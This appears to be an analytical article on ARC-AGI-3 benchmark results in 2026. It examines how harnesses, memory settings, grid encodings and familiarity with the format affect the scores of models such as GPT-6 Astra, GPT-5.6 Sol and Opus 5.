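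The headline goes too far, however. These are the scores of both models with and without the two settings:

| | Private reasoning discarded | Reasoning kept and history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, public games** | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| **GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games** | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra is about 49 points ahead in the first column and 62 in the second, so the settings alone don't produce a score near 100. The two sets of games differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize's documents disagree about which is harder, but Sol's official scores on them were less than six points apart. Both the model and the harness clearly affected the scores.

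TNW also argues that OpenAI achieved the score with an assembled system but sells a model. However, TNW notes that any developer can use the adapter's features through OpenAI's service, so customers can buy the same combination. TNW has a stronger case in asking for stable figures, because OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6 per cent and the live version 99.99. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6 at the max setting and 99.9 at the high setting, so OpenAI may have switched to the better one. Choosing the best of six settings added less than two points to the adapter's average.

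### Harnesses that add a strategy

Some harnesses do more than preserve a model's memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games this way, compared with 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's two settings. The higher score is self-reported, and the researchers used more reasoning to rerun games that had scored below 80 and kept the higher result, which favours their harness.

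Much of the extra 57 points probably came from help rather than a better interface. Sol still had to discover the rules, but people had told it to treat the game as a scientific problem and given it a method for doing so. Testing predictions and planning are among the skills ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure. The score is good evidence of what Sol can do with that method, but not that it would have thought of the method itself.

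In a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. Astra chose those tools itself, but ARC Prize likewise attributes the results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

### Scores since September

Several newer models have perfect or nearly perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, and 97.72 for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00 for GPT-6.2 in November. The list has no column for the harness. If these scores came from provider adapters, other companies' models can match Astra when they keep their reasoning. If they came from the Standard harness, the newest models have also overcome the handicap that lowered Astra's score by more than a third of the maximum.

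The four models' scores are too close together to rank the models. A model that fails only the last level of a six-level game loses 6/21 of that game's score, which lowers its average over 55 games by about half a point. The gap between the first and last of the four models equals about five such failures.

Weaker models still score close to zero. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, got 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with static puzzles, but 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The interactive test requires exploration, which the puzzles don't, but it also relies more on memory. A tester would have to rule out the harness as a cause before attributing the whole drop to poor exploration.

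### How the grid is written

People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture, whereas OpenAI says the models in its tests received each grid as text. A person can see a gap in a wall at a glance, but a model reading rows of numbers has to work out which numbers line up vertically.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested different encodings with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one public game. The model used between 200 and 300 actions without finishing when it was given raw numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it was given a picture. It finished in 12 when a description of the layout was added, and in 6 when it could also write search programs. With a human baseline of about 10 actions, finishing in 24 scores 17 per cent and finishing in 12 scores 69 per cent.

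The difference in results between numbers and a picture is striking, but Banwait ran each version only once, on one level. He concludes that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark. His other evidence is weaker. On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions after reading a briefing that explained what the objects did. The briefing gave away part of the answer, because working out what objects do is part of the skill being tested.

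Banwait also built an agent from an open model. On the public games, it scored 63.5 per cent with an automatic description of the grid and 59.4 per cent without one. The four-point difference between the two runs could be chance, but its small size suggests that better descriptions help much less once an agent has other good tools.

ARC Prize disagrees with Banwait, arguing that perception and the reply format aren't limiting factors. It cites Claude Opus 4.6, which scored zero on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. But that harness let the model use Python to retrieve and transform its earlier observations. The result shows that the text contained enough information to win, but it doesn't show that the model could read it equally well unaided. On another game Opus scored zero both with and without the harness, so something else must have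 held it back there.

The encoding probably matters little now for the strongest models. Strands Agents, which is not a neutral source on its own product, says that its harness got Opus 5 through every level without screenshots. If ARC Prize's adapter sends the usual text grids, reading them can hardly have lowered Astra's scores either, because those scores are close to the maximum.

Banwait found that shortening the text by sending only the cells that had changed made it harder for a model to connect an action with a distant effect, for example when a switch alters an icon across the grid.

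The reply format should cause fewer losses than misplaced clicks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* accepts either ordinary text containing an action's name or a structured reply, and it retries invalid structured replies. To click, however, the model must give two numbers from 0 to 63 where a person just points, and a valid click on the wrong cell still counts as an action.

### Knowing the format in advance

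A model can also benefit from already being familiar with this kind of test. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3, while solving one of the earlier static puzzles, used the benchmark's usual colour names for the numbers in the grid, although the prompt hadn't mentioned those names. Keeping the games secret protects against memorised answers, but not against practice on thousands of similar games.

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead in July to stronger reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one puzzle, which were common ones, before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar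 way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. Two puzzles are weak evidence, and the two benchmarks may demand different skills. Opus 5's higher score is valid if such training taught it to explore any unfamiliar game, but if the model learned only what ARC-AGI-3's designers tend to do, the score overstates how well it would discover the rules of anything else.
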